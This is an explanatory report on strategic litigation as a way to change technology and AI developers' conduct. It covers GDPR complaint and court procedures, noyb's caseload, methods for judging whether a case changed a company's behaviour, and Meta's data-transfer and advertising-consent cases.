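# Strategic litigation as a way to change what AI developers do

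## What is strategic litigation, and how does a case reach an AI developer?

Strategic litigation is legal action meant to affect practice, policy or law beyond the parties to the case. Civil-rights lawyers, environmental campaigners and large companies have used it. Non-profit groups now use it against companies that collect personal data and build AI systems, while injured individuals, copyright holders and governments bring their own cases.

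Definitions of strategic litigation differ on whether a case has to succeed. In *Strategic Litigation in EU Law*, the legal scholars Cebulak, Morvillo and Salomon (2024) define it by purpose. The litigants want to win in court and also to achieve a wider political, social or economic result. This definition is neutral about the cause, so it includes cases in which pharmaceutical companies and airlines have used EU law to loosen regulation. The Digital Freedom Fund, a European non-profit that funds strategic cases, defines them more narrowly in its *About Us*, as cases that have an impact beyond the people directly involved, achieve wider legal, policy or societal change, and belong to a wider strategy or movement. Read literally, this excludes cases that changed nothing, which makes the definition hard to use for measuring how often strategic litigation works. Purpose is the better criterion,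 although it can be hard for outsiders to establish. Cebulak and colleagues concede that classifying a case with certainty would require interviews with the applicants and their lawyers.

An ordinary claim for compensation starts with somebody's loss and succeeds when the company pays. A strategic case may go to the same court, under the same law, and ask for the same money, but the litigants choose it for different reasons and judge its success differently. Before she became a Supreme Court judge, Ruth Bader Ginsburg worked at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and wanted the Court to extend the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to women. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Litigation as an instrument for social change* recounts how she selected a case that an all-male bench would receive well, worded her argument cautiously, and won. Lawyers call this a test case, meaning one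 brought to obtain a ruling on an unsettled legal question. Most litigation is harder to classify, and a claim that began for private reasons can turn out to matter for everyone.

### Who brings the cases

The most active European litigant on data protection is noyb, a Vienna non-profit founded by the lawyer Max Schrems. It enforces the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. In autumn 2026 noyb counted 890 cases, 408 of them still pending. It is small for that caseload, with a team of twenty and an income of about €1.56 million according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Roughly three quarters of that income came from supporters' fees and donations. According to the same report, noyb's work has led to €2 billion in fines, though regulators imposed them and companies have yet to pay many of them because of appeals.

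With so few staff, noyb has to choose its cases. It looks for practices that affect many people, preferably across a whole industry, and weighs the likely result against the effort. To decide where to file, it compares countries' court fees, processing times and regulators' expertise. Some filings are test cases on disputed points of law. In others, which it calls enforcement actions, the law is already clear and noyb wants a regulator to apply it. It avoids weak cases because it believes a loss can damage the broader cause.

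Privacy International, a London charity, and the ACLU in the United States have wider agendas, and both sue governments as well as companies. Tech Justice Law is younger. The lawyer Meetali Jain founded it in 2023, according to a University of Mississippi profile (2025), and it concentrates on harm from AI chatbots. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) credits Jain with filing the first wrongful-death cases against generative AI companies. Other groups support litigation, such as the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit concerned with how technology affects people, which says in *Policy in Action* that it helped launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google.

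Funders support some of these groups. The Digital Freedom Fund, which noyb lists as a backer, has awarded €5.5 million through 150 grants, an average of about €37,000. It can support a case from the first research to the enforcement of a judgment. In June 2025 it set up the *AI and Digital Infrastructure Hub*, a programme for AI cases covering issues from discriminatory systems to the environmental effects of data centres. *Let's take AI to Court* (Kekana and Giannopoulou, 2025) describes a retreat that October to which each participant brought a case in preparation. Working groups then questioned one another about legal planning, campaigning, publicity and what would happen after a judgment.

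Many important cases have no non-profit behind them. An author may sue over copyright, a regulator may open an inquiry on its own initiative, and a state may sue on behalf of its residents. Even when a non-profit's lawyers run a case, the claimant is often a private person with a personal reason for suing.

### A complaint to a data protection authority

Most of the law these litigants use is older than the products they complain about. Data protection law applies to a developer when it gathers web pages about people, stores users' conversations or monitors the workers who help train its models. On 27 October 2026, for example, noyb announced five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, alleging that its training platform Outlier illegally surveils European workers. Consumer and product law applies once a company offers a chatbot to the public, and newer AI-specific laws add some further ways to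 complain.

Article 77 of the GDPR (European Union, 2016) gives everyone whose personal data a company processes the right to complain to a data protection authority, the national privacy regulator. Complaining is free, and people can do it where they live, where they work or where the alleged breach took place. Article 80 allows them to authorise a non-profit to act for them if it has public-interest aims in its statutes and is active in data protection. Each country may also let such organisations complain without anyone's authorisation.

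The authority investigates the complaint and decides it. It can order a company to change how it handles data, ban the processing and impose a fine, but only the courts can award compensation. If the authority does not handle the complaint, or gives the complainant no news for three months, the complainant can sue the authority.

Complaints about large technology companies rarely stay with the authority that received them. noyb's complaint against Facebook went through the usual stages and one unusual one. noyb filed it on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, and argued that Facebook was forcing users to consent to the use of their data.

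Facebook has its main EU establishment in Dublin, so the complaint soon went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, cases about a company's cross-border processing are led by the national authority in the country of its main EU establishment, often Ireland. Another authority may handle a matter that affects only its own country, unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take it over.

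During an investigation, an authority can demand information, carry out audits and get access to a company's premises and equipment. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for this stage; new deadlines apply only to cross-border cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027, as the law firm Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains.

The DPC produced a draft decision in 2021 and sent it to the other authorities concerned. Authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection" to such a draft. If none objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft and the others have two more weeks to object. In the Facebook case several authorities objected, and the DPC referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the heads of the national authorities sit.

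The EDPB has one month to settle such a dispute by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the matter is complex. After that a simple majority is enough, and the chair breaks a tie. The lead authority must follow the EDPB's ruling and adopt its own final decision within a month. In December 2022 the EDPB found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had used people's data for advertising without a valid legal basis. The DPC announced its decision and a fine in January 2023.

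Either side can challenge a final decision in the courts of the country whose authority made it. Unusually, the DPC then sued the EDPB in the Facebook case. The EDPB had also held that the DPC should have investigated Facebook's use of sensitive data, and the DPC considered this an overreach. The EU's General Court dismissed the DPC's claims on 29 January 2025. By then the complaint was more than six and a half years old, and the DPC still had to investigate part of it.

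In exceptional circumstances, any authority concerned can impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. It can also ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the EDPB must adopt within two weeks. This faster procedure could matter a good deal if a company is about to start training a model on people's data.

### Court actions in Europe

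A lawsuit against the company avoids the exchange between authorities. Under Article 79 of the GDPR, people can sue a company where it has an establishment or where they live, so an Austrian user can take a company based in Ireland to an Austrian court. The judge can order the company to comply and award compensation for financial loss or non-material damage such as distress. Lawsuits usually cost more than complaints, but noyb says they are often more powerful. They also suit test cases, because a national court can refer a question of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice, and courts across the EU must follow the answer. Copyright holders also sue in civil courts, but under copyright law.

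Non-profits can be limited in how they use this route. Austria, noyb's home country, did not allow them to bring GDPR damages claims on other people's behalf, even when those people had asked them to, according to the *Applied country report Austria 2024* (2024).

The European Union's Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828) partly fills the gap. A representative action is a case that a qualified organisation brings on behalf of many consumers, before a court or, in some countries, an administrative authority. The directive covers data protection, among other subjects, according to the official summary in EUR-Lex's *Consumer protection*. Member states decide which organisations qualify. To sue across borders, an organisation must be non-profit, have done a year of public work for consumers, publish its sources of funding, and be independent of businesses with an economic interest in the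 case. noyb has this status in Austria and Ireland. The first three organisations to obtain it in Ireland were digital rights groups, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Digital Rights Ireland added to consumer-action list* (2025).

The organisation can ask for an injunction, redress, or both. An injunction is much easier to seek, because no consumer has to sign up and the organisation doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. This helps in disputes about training data, where one person's loss may be nearly impossible to measure. Redress means compensation, repair, a refund or something similar. In a redress case, each country decides whether its consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. The organisation can also ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. However,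 the directive rules out punitive damages, and the loser of a redress case normally pays the winner's costs, which is a serious risk for a group of noyb's size.

There is little experience so far with using these actions against AI developers. noyb's public register of them lists an injunction against Meta over AI training as "planned", with no court chosen. The only action it lists as filed, in Vienna on 9 June 2026, concerns a credit agency.

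### Suits in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and litigants there rely more on injury and consumer protection law. An injured person or a bereaved family can sue a developer for negligence, or argue that the chatbot was a defective product. Tiffany Brown, litigation counsel at Tech Justice Law, sets out the defective product argument in an episode of the podcast Margin of Thought and disputes that a disclaimer protects the company. Customers who say a company misled them can bring consumer claims, sometimes as a class action for everyone in the same position.

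A judge rules on the law, and if the case reaches trial, a jury usually decides the facts and the damages. Before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents in a stage called discovery. Discovery can matter as much as the verdict to a litigant who wants to learn what a company knew about a risk and when.

The organizations that file these suits are easy to mistake for the claimants. In May 2026, parents sued OpenAI over their son's death from an overdose, which they blame on medical advice from ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law filed the suit with the Social Media Victims Law Center and a project at Yale Law School, according to Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*. The parents are the claimants, so they decide whether to settle or continue.

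A state attorney general, the chief law officer of a US state, can sue a company under state consumer protection law without an injured client if they believe its conduct is unfair or deceptive. They can usually demand documents before filing suit. The court can order the company to stop the conduct, pay civil penalties to the state and return money to consumers. A non-profit may supply the first complaint or the evidence, but the attorney general controls the case.

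### What a court or regulator can order

Fines punish the company, and the money goes to the government. The maximum fine for the more serious GDPR breaches is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For other breaches, it is half that.

In a corrective order, a regulator tells a company to answer a user's request, erase data, or bring a practice into line with the law by a set date. A company that ignores the order risks a fine at the higher level.

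An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An interim injunction applies before the final judgment, which matters when a company could finish training a model before the trial begins.

Damages compensate people for what they have suffered. American courts can sometimes add punitive damages, to punish especially bad conduct and deter others.

A settlement ends the case by agreement, generally with no ruling on who was right. The terms can include payment, a change to the product, or both. In an EU representative action for redress, the court or authority has to review them. Settlements can be difficult for an organisation that took the case to get a ruling, because the client may reasonably prefer guaranteed money now to years of appeals, and the lawyer has to respect that choice.

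## How can a case change a company's conduct, and how would we know that it did?

The result in court is a poor guide to how a case affected a company. A company that loses can pay the fine and carry on as before, and one that wins can still change its behaviour because the case was expensive or embarrassing. What the company did afterwards is better evidence, and what to look for depends on how the case put pressure on it.

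### Channels of influence

A court can change a company's conduct most directly through a binding order. *The Impact of Strategic Human Rights Litigation on Corporate Behaviour* (Birchall, Deva and Nolan, 2023) describes a Dutch lawsuit that four farmers and the environmental group Milieudefensie brought against Shell over oil pollution in Nigeria. The court ordered Shell to install a leak warning system, and an inspector can check whether it is there. An order to a technology company should likewise produce an observable change that matches the order's terms and appears around its deadline. If the company makes the change only in the country where the order applies, the order is very probably the cause.

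The expected cost of litigation can influence a company before any ruling. Managers compare what a practice earns with the fines, damages and legal fees it may bring, and drop the practice if the risk is too great. Outsiders rarely see this calculation, but they may see the company set money aside in its accounts, hire compliance staff or withdraw a feature soon after receiving a claim.

Litigation can also force a company to disclose documents. In a US lawsuit, claimants may obtain internal emails and test results through discovery, though judges often restrict who else can read them. If the documents become public, regulators, journalists and other claimants can use them. We would then expect later complaints and inquiries to cite the documents, and the company may change the practice they exposed.

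Reputational damage matters most to companies that the public knows by name. When Cambodian villagers sued the Thai sugar producer Mitr Phol, which they accused of seizing their land, the case attracted little international attention. Campaigners instead put pressure on the well-known companies that bought its sugar, according to Birchall and colleagues. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) suggests that something similar could happen in online advertising, where website publishers might hesitate to work with an advertising network that the public criticises. Signs of reputational pressure include lost customers, investors selling their shares and, occasionally, an explanation from the company. After it was indicted in 2021 for complicity in torture, Nexa Technologies announced that it would stop selling surveillance technology because it could not manage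 the legal and reputational risks.

A precedent can affect companies that took no part in the case. Zambian villagers sued the mining company Vedanta in London over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a parent company can owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms, if it supervises the subsidiary closely enough. *Strategic Business and Human Rights Litigation* (Aristova, 2025) explains how this ruling opened the way to claims against companies that merely buy from a supplier. In one such claim, 7,263 Malawian tobacco farmers are suing British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco, and the High Court refused to dismiss the case in 2021. If a precedent influences other companies, the original defendant's rivals should change their contracts or practices after the ruling. A settlement before judgment usually gives them no reason to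 change.

New legislation reaches further still, and even a lost case can help bring it about. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Karachi killed 258 workers. Four victims' representatives sued the German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, and a German court dismissed the claim in 2019 because it came too late. Campaigners used the defeat to argue for a law on supply chains, which came into force in 2023. They already wanted such a law, so it is uncertain how much the case contributed. The link is much clearer in another example from Birchall and colleagues. In a case brought by Cambodian workers, a US appeals court held in 2022 that an anti-trafficking law did not cover companies that tried to benefit from forced labour but failed. Non-profits lobbied Congress, which amended that provision within nine months.

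### Early orders and late fines

The expected cost of a fine in today's money is

pF / (1 + r)^t

where p is the probability that the company will eventually have to pay, F is the amount of the fine, t is the number of years until payment, and r is the discount rate, roughly the yearly return the company could earn on the money in the meantime.

A hypothetical company estimates that it has a 30 per cent chance of being fined €400 million in seven years. The expected fine is €120 million, which is equivalent to about €62 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If a court instead delayed a product that would have earned the company €20 million a month, an 11-month delay would cost €220 million, about three and a half times the present value of the expected fine.

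The comparison slightly overstates the order's advantage, because it treats the order as certain and the fine as only a risk. Before the court decides, the company may think that the order is unlikely too. At the same 30 per cent probability, the order's expected cost is €66 million, close to that of the fine. But the fine needs a headline figure of €400 million to have that effect, while the order would have to cost the company only €220 million. To match an order that the company knows is coming, a fine with the same odds and delay as before would have to be about €1.4 billion.

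An order also stops the practice, whereas a company awaiting a fine can continue it. At €20 million a month, the invented company would earn €1.68 billion, before discounting, in the seven years before it had to pay. This is a strong reason for a litigant who wants to change how a product works to ask for an early order. But a judge then has to decide quickly on limited evidence and may hold up a lawful product. In some countries, a claimant who obtains an interim injunction and then loses the case must compensate the company, which a small non-profit may be unable to afford.

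Real values of p are hard to establish. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) reports the average for 2018 to 2023. At that rate, the expected cost of the invented fine would be less than €3 million. But most of those cases were nothing like a major investigation of a technology company, so the average probably understates the risk to a large company. Some fines also remain unpaid for years.

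The formula leaves out costs such as lawyers' fees, compensation claims that follow a fine, and the loss of investors' confidence. *GDPR* (2024), a paper on employees' views of the regulation, cites a study by Ford and colleagues that found abnormal share-price losses of around 1 per cent three days after the announcement of a fine. These losses far exceeded the fines, though researchers disagree about whether such losses last. But a delayed product may recover some of its sales later, in which case €220 million is too high.

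The formula also assumes that a company knows the law and calculates whether to obey it. Some companies do, and for them "non-compliance becomes an option", as the legal scholar Julia Black puts it in a remark quoted in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*. Others break the law out of ignorance, and telling them what it requires may be enough to make them comply. Inside a large company, the people who know the law may also disagree with the people who decide on the product.

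### What data protection professionals think works

In a 65-question survey in November 2023, noyb asked more than 1,000 data protection professionals at European companies what makes their employers comply. It recruited them through its social media accounts and its newsletter, which many people in the field read.

In noyb's *DPO survey* (2024), 74 per cent of respondents expected an authority to find "relevant violations" if it inspected an average company that handles user data. Most still thought that the GDPR had significantly improved companies' handling of data, and 59 per cent believed that most companies mostly complied with its core rules. These answers are consistent, since a company can follow most of the rules and break an important one.

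Fines appeared to be the strongest influence. Of the respondents, 67.4 per cent said that a decision with a fine against their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5 per cent said that even a fine on another organisation would have an effect. The small gap between these figures is the most interesting result for strategic litigation. If the figures are accurate, a fine on one company also influences many that no regulator has investigated, so a non-profit with a staff of twenty can affect an industry through a handful of cases. In addition, 52 per cent said that another company's loss of reputation helped.

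Respondents considered softer methods much less influential. Forty-six per cent said that guidelines from the EDPB were not influential, and only 23 per cent found them somewhat influential. Pressure from colleagues may be one reason. Nearly half the respondents said that sales and marketing staff had pressed them to limit compliance, and about a third had felt such pressure from senior management. A data protection officer in that position may find it easier to persuade colleagues by citing a competitor's fine than by citing a guideline.

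These percentages may be roughly right, but they are not estimates for European companies as a whole. People who follow noyb are probably more interested in enforcement than their colleagues, and those who chose to answer may be more interested still. Data protection officers also have a stake in the result, because strict regulators make them more important to their employers. So does noyb, which files complaints that ask for fines. In January 2025 it cited the same two figures in arguing that authorities should impose more fines.

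The survey also recorded what respondents believed would influence their bosses, but nobody checked whether those bosses had changed anything. A later survey, whose respondents were recruited in the same way, shows how unreliable self-reports can be. noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) analyses 510 responses from July 2025, in which the hours people reported spending on GDPR tasks added up to far more than a realistic working week. noyb acknowledged this and said that the sample was not representative, but argued that comparisons between tasks were still useful. The same reasoning would apply to the 2023 survey, so its ranking of fines above guidelines deserves more trust than its exact figures.

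Even the ranking has evidence against it. The *Data Controller Study 2025* (2025), commissioned by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, surveyed a representative sample of 2,320 organisations. Among those that had heard of the ICO, 74 per cent agreed that its resources clarified what the law requires, and 59 per cent had used its materials or services in the previous year. But 72 per cent of the sample were sole traders, and an organisation can find guidance useful without giving up a profitable practice because of it. Guidance may well help a small business that wants to comply but do little to change a large one that has decided to risk breaking the law.

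Observing what companies do is a better way to detect changes in their conduct than asking them. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) tracked the consent notices on websites over six years and found a general trend towards greater privacy. Regulators' guidance and enforcement were both pivotal, and website owners initiated most of the improvements themselves. This counts against the idea that companies ignore guidelines, but guidance may work mainly when companies believe that a fine could follow.

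### A framework for judging the effects

Birchall and colleagues developed the most detailed framework for judging how litigation affects companies. They studied human rights cases, including ones about forced labour and pollution, but the framework can apply to technology companies too. From a database of 219 lawsuits, they kept the 121 that had finished and chose 11 of those for close study. They also interviewed 28 people, including campaigners, lawyers for both sides and business representatives.

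The framework has 16 indicators in six categories, four of which cover benefits: raising awareness, changing corporate culture, remedying harm, and shaping laws and policies. For example, the indicators for corporate culture are whether the company changed its approach to human rights, whether it responded to pressure on its reputation, and whether its whole industry changed. One industry changed after a 1999 case over working conditions in garment factories on the Pacific island of Saipan. The settlement covered 26 retailers and 23 factories and created a code of conduct with monitoring.

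In the remaining two categories, a case does harm, either by making corporate behaviour worse or by hurting the people who sue. One danger is a bad precedent. Villagers from Burma (now Myanmar) sued the oil company Unocal under a US law, the Alien Tort Statute, and their case raised hopes that companies would answer in American courts for abuses abroad. Later rulings, including one by the Supreme Court in 2013, narrowed the statute. Governments can also legislate against litigants. Papua New Guinea did this when it passed a law protecting the mining company BHP from pollution claims, which stayed in force until 2013.

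Litigation can also make companies more secretive. After a claimant accused Nike of making misleading statements about its social responsibility, the company restricted what it published, including its annual report on the subject. Lawyers advised companies to disclose less after the Vedanta ruling, because a parent company that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries may become liable for them. One lawyer told Birchall and colleagues that companies had changed their published material to protect themselves legally, without any improvement in human rights. An AI developer that publishes its safety test results could also start disclosing less if claimants used those results against it.

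The people who bring a case can suffer most from it. After 14 migrant workers won compensation from a Thai chicken farm, the company filed more than a dozen lawsuits against workers, activists and journalists. Chilean claimants who sued a Swedish mining company over toxic waste had to pay €3.2 million in costs when the court ruled that they had sued too late. The Dutch case against Shell took 15 years and ended in €15 million of compensation for the affected communities, but all four farmers who sued died before it was over.

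The framework's main strength is that it requires evaluators to look for such harm, but it doesn't say how to weigh one effect against another. If an evaluator scores each indicator, a case could score well for publicity and campaigning even though the company's conduct stayed the same. Eleven cases chosen for their variety also can't show how often litigation succeeds. The Freedom Fund, which invests in programmes to change corporate behaviour, commissioned the study, yet the study's conclusion is modest. It describes the systemic effect on companies as "slow and patchy" and finds that litigation generally works better alongside campaigns and pressure from investors. Combining them is sensible for litigants, but it makes the lawsuit's contribution harder to isolate.

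### A test for giving a case credit

Some funders already ask for evidence of a case's contribution. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025) requires each claimed outcome to include a defined change, an explanation of how the funded work contributed to it and supporting evidence. By the end of 2024 the fund had logged 221 outcomes, of which 179 met the standard. In *Tackling the Impact Measurement Challenge* (Regan, 2020), the consultant who helped to design the system suggests that evaluators also ask whether the claim is in proportion to the evidence and to the size and timing of the litigation, and whether anyone independent has verified it.

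However, the fund counts many kinds of outcome, and 37 per cent of those that met its standard concerned the digital rights field itself, such as better coordination between groups. A test of whether a case changed a company's conduct has to be narrower, and five questions cover most of what matters.

1. What changed? The best evidence is a change in conduct, such as deleted data, a withdrawn feature or a different training method. A new policy is weaker evidence. Occidental Petroleum adopted its first human rights policy in 2004, a year after claimants sued it over a bombing in Colombia, but the policy alone doesn't show that its operations changed.

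2. When did it change? A company that announced a change before it knew of the case did not make it because of the case. The change may still come well before a judgment. The UK Home Office agreed to shelve an algorithm for sorting visa applications after two non-profits, Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, filed a claim.

3. Who acted? noyb attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023 to its own litigation. Most of that came from two cases against Meta, in which the Irish DPC imposed the fines after the EDPB had intervened. A fair account credits noyb with starting the process and the authorities with the decisions.

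4. What else could explain it? Companies also change products because of new laws, competitors or falling sales. Use of websites fell furthest below its expected level seven to nine months after the GDPR took effect, around the time that the French regulator fined Google €50 million. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) warns that this timing does not establish that the fine was responsible. A comparison with similar companies, or with countries where the case had no force, can help to rule out other causes.

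5. Did it last? Meta's 2024 pause in training AI on Europeans' posts, for example, was temporary. A campaigner told Birchall and colleagues about a well-known oil spill case that many people consider a success because the community received compensation. Oil still leaks in the region.

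## What did a decade of privacy complaints change at the large technology companies?

Privacy complaints have brought down two international agreements and led to some of the largest fines in European data protection. The complaints have changed companies' legal arguments and consent screens more than their use of data. Users of Facebook and Instagram can now refuse some tracking that they once had to accept. This is a gain for users, although several regulators and courts also contributed to it.

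### Transfers to the United States

EU law restricts the export of personal data to countries that protect it less well. The European Commission can lift the restriction with an adequacy decision, a finding that a country's protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. In 2000 the Commission accepted an arrangement with the US called Safe Harbor. American companies promised to respect certain privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforced the promises.

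In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how the agency obtained data from American internet companies. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to the DPC that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could collect it. He acted for himself, since noyb did not yet exist. The DPC declined to investigate, and Schrems challenged that decision in court. The Irish judge referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015.

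Facebook kept transferring data to the US, relying largely on standard contractual clauses, a Commission template in which the American recipient promises to protect the data. In 2016 the Commission adopted a second agreement with the US, Privacy Shield. Schrems had meanwhile rewritten his complaint to attack Facebook's use of the clauses, and the DPC asked the courts whether they were valid. In July 2020, the Court of Justice upheld the clauses on condition that companies add safeguards where the recipient's country offers too little protection, but it struck down Privacy Shield. The court invalidated both agreements because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

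The DPC opened an inquiry into Facebook a month later, but legal proceedings in Ireland halted it until May 2021. In a draft decision in July 2022, the DPC found the transfers unlawful and proposed suspending them without imposing a fine. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*, all 47 other authorities agreed about the breach and the suspension. Four also wanted a fine, and two of those four wanted Meta to deal with the data it had already sent. The DPC thought this went too far and referred the dispute to the EDPB, which required the fine. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend transfers and six months to stop unlawfully storing and using Europeans' data in the US.

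In *Our Response to the Decision on Facebook's EU-US Data Transfers*, Meta executives Clegg and Newstead (2023) argued that the company had acted in good faith and had used the same clauses as thousands of other companies. They wrote that no business could resolve the underlying conflict between US surveillance law and European privacy rights. This is a fair objection to singling out Meta, though it doesn't make the transfers lawful.

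Meta took the orders seriously. The head of its Irish office, Anne O'Leary, told the High Court in Dublin that Facebook would have to close to European users in October. She put the lost revenue at about €664 million, a little over half the fine, according to Echo Live's *Meta gets short stay over DPC data transfer to US decision*. She was asking the court to suspend the orders, so she had reason to stress the harm. The judge granted only a short stay.

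A new political agreement eventually rescued Meta. On 10 July 2023 the Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the third such agreement, and Meta began to rely on it on 7 September, more than a month before the first deadline. Meyer (2023), in *Meta won't have to pull Facebook and Instagram out of Europe*, noted that the reprieve might be temporary. Meta also continued its appeals. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held, in a case about WhatsApp, that companies can challenge the EDPB's binding decisions directly. According to Newman (2026), in *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*, that ruling allowed Meta's challenge to the €1.2 billion fine to proceed.

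Ten years of litigation changed the contracts under which Facebook sent data to the US and added safeguards that the DPC found inadequate, but did not stop the transfers. The litigation had more effect on governments. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and set up a Data Protection Review Court for complaints from Europeans. These measures responded to the 2020 ruling, so Schrems deserves much of the credit for them, though he thinks poorly of the result. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) argues that the new court is really part of the executive, that its independence rests on an order the president can change, and that the third agreement largely copies the first two.

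The Framework is still in force. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld it against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, who appealed on 31 October. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, still considered the Framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. One such change came in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the FTC without cause. The Commission's adequacy decision relies on an independent FTC 259 times, by noyb's count, and the EDPB has asked the Commission to review the decision.

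American and European officials say the ruling does not endanger the agreement. They told a conference in November 2026 that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that the judgment chiefly concerns the commercial side of the Framework (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Latombe's appeal was still pending then, and Schrems had not yet filed the new challenge he was preparing. More than 3,700 organisations take part in the Framework, so a third annulment would again affect far more companies than Meta.

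### From forced consent to a paid option

noyb's forced-consent complaints of 25 May 2018 concerned something closer to Meta's business, which is the use of personal data to choose advertisements. noyb filed for a Facebook user in Austria, an Instagram user in Belgium and a WhatsApp user in Germany. Each service had asked its users to accept new terms or stop using it, and noyb argued that consent under such pressure was not free.

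Meta replied that it did not need consent for the advertising. The GDPR lets a company use a person's data when this is necessary for a contract with them, and Meta argued that personalised advertising was part of the service it had promised its users. The DPC largely agreed. In its 2021 draft decision on Facebook, it proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million because Meta had explained the legal basis badly.

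The EDPB rejected the contract argument in December 2022. The DPC's final decisions, dated 31 December 2022 and announced on 4 January 2023, imposed fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. The Facebook fine was at least five times what the DPC had proposed. Later in January, the DPC fined WhatsApp €5.5 million in a decision about using data to improve the service and keep it secure.

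Meta then had three months to bring its advertising into line with the law. Its legal basis and the choices it offers have changed several times since 2018.

| From | Legal basis for personalised ads | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Contract | Accept the terms or leave |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interests | Object through a form |
| November 2023 | Consent | Agree, or pay from €9.99 a month for no ads |
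| November 2024 | Consent | Agree, pay from €5.99, or choose less personalised ads |
| January 2026 | Consent | Choose between sharing all their data and sharing less, or pay |

Meta's switch to "legitimate interests" as its legal ground in April 2023 was a direct result of noyb's complaints, because it came at the DPC's deadline. But it was mostly a change of wording. This ground lets a company use people's data without consent if its reasons outweigh their rights. Meta continued to personalise advertising for everyone who did not object, and few people can have known that the legal ground had changed.

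Meta relied on this second ground for seven months. In July 2023 the Court of Justice held that Meta's interest in personalised advertising could not replace users' consent. The case arose from the German competition authority's 2019 action against Facebook. Ten days after the ruling, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, ordered a temporary ban on Meta's behavioural advertising to Norwegians, backed by daily fines from August. It acted partly because it thought Meta had failed to comply with the decisions in noyb's cases. At the end of October the EDPB extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Meta announced its paid ad-free option within days.

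Meta stopped using paying subscribers' personal data to show them advertisements. Everyone else who stayed had to click a consent button, after which Meta could personalise their advertisements as before. noyb and consumer groups complained that consent was still not freely given when the alternative was paying.

Less personalised advertising was a bigger step, because users could reduce the data Meta used without paying. Meta chose these advertisements mainly from what someone was looking at during a session, plus a few details such as age and location. Meta (2025) told investors that it had introduced the option after feedback from the European Commission under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, so complaints under the GDPR were not the immediate cause. In a later compliance report, Meta (2026) claimed to have "overhauled its entire business model"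 for European regulation. It was unusually open about the threat of a fine influencing a product, saying that it disagreed with the Commission's reading of the law but negotiated "to avoid significant fines".

The Commission still fined Meta €200 million in April 2025, because Meta had offered users only a choice between consent and payment before it added the option of less personalised advertisements. *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026), by BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, says that users first had to choose between advertisements and no advertisements, and that only those who chose advertisements then saw the less personalised option. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users an "effective choice" from January, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Says Meta to Give Users Choice on Personalized Ads Under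 DMA* (2025).

noyb can fairly claim to have removed Meta's first legal basis and to have helped expose the second. It can't claim the less personalised option as its own victory. The German case might have forced Meta to ask for consent without noyb, and the Commission then made refusal easier. How far Meta's use of data has fallen depends on how many people choose the new options, and a redesigned screen could change that number without any change in the law.

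One part of the 2018 complaints could still affect how Meta handles the data itself. The EDPB demanded an investigation of sensitive information, such as data about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, and the DPC challenged that demand in court. The General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025. It held that other authorities may object to what a draft decision leaves out, and that the EDPB may therefore require the lead authority to address the omission. The ruling did not oblige Meta to change anything, but it prevents a lead authority from avoiding a difficult issue by leaving it out of the inquiry.

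### The 2014 suit over access

Schrems sued Facebook's Irish subsidiary in Vienna in 2014, again as a private person, to obtain all the data it held about him and to stop uses he considered unlawful. He also tried to make the case a mass action by including claims he had collected from other users around the world. In 2018 the Court of Justice allowed him to sue in Austria as a consumer, but only over his own claims.

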